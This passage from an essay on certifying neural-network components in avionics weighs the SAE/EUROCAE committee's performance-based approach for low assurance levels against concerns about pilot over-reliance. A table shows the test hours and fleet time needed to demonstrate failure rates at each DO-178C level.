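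The SAE and EUROCAE committee expects controlled development and measured performance to be enough for functions up to level C. Aviation has never required the same depth of understanding at every level. DO-178C has no objective for reviewing source code at level D, so it would be odd to demand complete knowledge of a network that performs an equally minor function. The committee also limits the risk by excluding levels A and B and systems that continue learning in service. Starting within these limits would give authorities the practical experience they now lack.

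A supporter of Bloomfield and Rushby's view could reply that a low assurance level already depends on the surrounding architecture. A missed alert from the braking system is a minor failure only because pilots also look for the sign. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much. If pilots gradually stopped looking because the alert usually worked, the same miss could have much more serious effects, with no change in the network or its test results. To support the low rating, developers would therefore need evidence about what pilots do as well as performance evidence.

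The two positions conflict less when a failure rate is high enough to measure. The table applies the earlier 3/*p* rule for 95% confidence to the usual quantitative safety objectives for large aeroplanes. It assumes a test fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day in independent conditions.

| Severity | Usual assurance level | Objective per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
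|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 days |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 300 days |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 82 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

At level D, developers can measure performance directly and repeat the test for each new version. At level C, a full test takes most of a year, and developers may have to repeat it after retraining unless they can reuse recorded inputs. At levels A and B, no realistic test could demonstrate the objective, so most of the confidence would have to come from understanding the component or from a guard that engineers understand.
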